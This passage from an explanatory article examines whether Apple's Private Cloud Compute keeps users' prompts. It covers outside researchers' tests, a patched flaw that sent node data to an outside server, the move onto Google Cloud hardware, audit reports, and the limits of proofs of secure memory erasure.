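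The team also sent PCC more than 40,000 requests and found that its answers did not depend on earlier ones. They suggest that such tests could prove Apple's privacy claims, but the tests can't prove that Apple keeps nothing. A server that copied every prompt to a disk and never read the copies would give the same answers as one that deleted the prompts, so no number of requests would reveal the copying. After the team reported its findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

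Drinor Selmanaj, a researcher at the security firm Sentry, found a more serious flaw using Apple's virtual environment. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that he could plant files on a node as it started up, and that he used this to send some of the node's operating data to a server he controlled. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the data included the length and timing of requests but no text from prompts. An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network, and there is no report that anyone used the flaw on Apple's live servers. Apple fixed it and paid Selmanaj $150,000.

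The altered node and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field that Selmanaj could inspect. Attestation had correctly identified the software, but the planted settings changed what that software did. A phone would therefore have trusted a node that was sending out data it should have kept. Selmanaj's discovery also counts in favour of Apple's approach, since he could look for the flaw only because Apple had given outsiders a working copy of the system. Customers of an ordinary cloud service would have had to wait for the company to find such a flaw or for someone to exploit it.

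### Conversations and Google's data centres

Apple promises not to keep a prompt after PCC returns the response. This is clear for a single request such as a summary, but less clear for a conversation, where the server needs to keep earlier messages. In July 2026, ConductAtlas captured a new contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. It includes an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", which means PCC now carries some data from one request to the next. Apple could still delete everything when the conversation ends, but a user would need to know the bound to tell how long a message might stay on a node. Other entries describe agents that use tools, and a way to look up data on servers outside PCC without revealing which records the user wanted. If an agent sends part of a prompt to an outside service, PCC's deletion rules don't cover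 that copy.

PCC has also moved beyond hardware that Apple controls. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run its most demanding new AI tasks on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs. This setup relies on confidential computing, which ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes as isolating a computation from everything else on the same machine. Google owns the machines, but only Apple-approved software can receive requests from Apple devices.

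Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two further protections against tampered hardware. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but can't rewrite existing ones without detection. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must also rely on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so an attacker who compromised only one couldn't forge it. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple had not disclosed which Google regions were involved, and that an updated security guide was still to come. ConductAtlas' list has no chapter on Google Cloud.

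Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. Google says its protected nodes use AMD-based hardware and cover both ordinary processors and TPUs, the chips it designed for AI. It promises that a user's data is available only to that user. Apple promises this too, and also promises to delete the data. Google's promise alone is weaker because it would allow Google to store encrypted copies that it couldn't read.

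### Contract, audit and verifiable design

A customer who wants to know whether a company keeps prompts can look for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What outsiders can check | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | OpenAI's zero-retention agreement | The wording of the promise | Logging in secret or by mistake |
| Audit report | EY's examination of how Apple prepares its nodes | The auditor's opinion and what it covered | Software flaws, and changes after the audit period |
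| Verifiable design | Apple's PCC | The software, and the attestation of each node | Undiscovered flaws, settings that attestation doesn't cover, physical attacks |

A contract lets the customer sue for damages, which gives the company a reason to be careful. It can also cover things that a phone can't check, such as whether Apple and the relay's operator exchange addresses, but it doesn't help the customer discover a breach.

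An auditor can look inside the company, which outside researchers usually can't do. Every quarter, Apple commissions a public report on PCC that covers the previous 12 months. For the year to 30 April 2026, EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls over preparing and protecting the nodes had been effective. For instance, a node can get a certificate only after staff from three separate Apple teams have taken part and the node has passed five checks.

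EY gave no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves, and its audit left out the physical security that three outside companies provide at data centres where Apple keeps some of its equipment. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports instead. EY doesn't allow most readers to rely on its report, and it acknowledges that controls of this kind can't rule out flaws in the technology. A system could therefore receive a favourable opinion and still have a flaw like the one Selmanaj found. The audited year also ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

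Verifiable design is the strongest of these kinds of evidence because people with no ties to Apple can look for flaws, and Apple pays them if they find one. It would also have helped in a case like OpenAI's. If a court ordered Apple to start keeping PCC prompts, Apple would probably have to release different software. The new release would appear in the public log, and researchers could find the change once Apple published the files. Apple could still start keeping prompts, since it decides which software its devices accept, but the change would be much harder to hide unless Apple could make it through settings that attestation doesn't cover.

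### Why erasing a memory isn't enough

An outsider could use a proof of secure erasure to check the deletion directly instead of studying the software. The checker fills a device's whole memory with new random data, then makes the device prove that it holds all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for the old data.

Suppose a server with 512 gigabytes of memory has secretly kept a 1,000-word prompt, which takes up about six kilobytes. The checker sends it 512 gigabytes of random data, so the server has to discard six kilobytes of that data to keep the prompt. The checker then asks for a fingerprint of the entire memory, combined with a number chosen after the transfer. The server can't calculate the right answer in advance, and its answer will be wrong if any of the data is missing. Asking for a few random pieces of the data instead would almost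 certainly miss the gap, since a six-kilobyte piece is only one of about 85 million.

The test assumes that the checker knows how much storage the device really has, because an undeclared disk could hold the prompt. The device also must not get help from another machine, which could store the missing six kilobytes or calculate the answer. A company couldn't run the test after every request, because filling the memory over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 41 seconds and wipes the model along with everything else. Replacing an encryption key, as PCC does when a node restarts, is much faster, but outsiders have to trust the hardware to discard the old key.

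Even a perfect proof of erasure applies only to one device at one moment. If the server had sent the prompt to another machine before the test began, the copy would survive and the server would still pass. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send six kilobytes in about 50 microseconds. To rule out such a copy, a checker has to know everything that could have left the server between the prompt's arrival and its deletion. For PCC, ruling it out depends on the limits on logging and staff access, and on finding flaws that let data out before deletion, like the one Selmanaj found.
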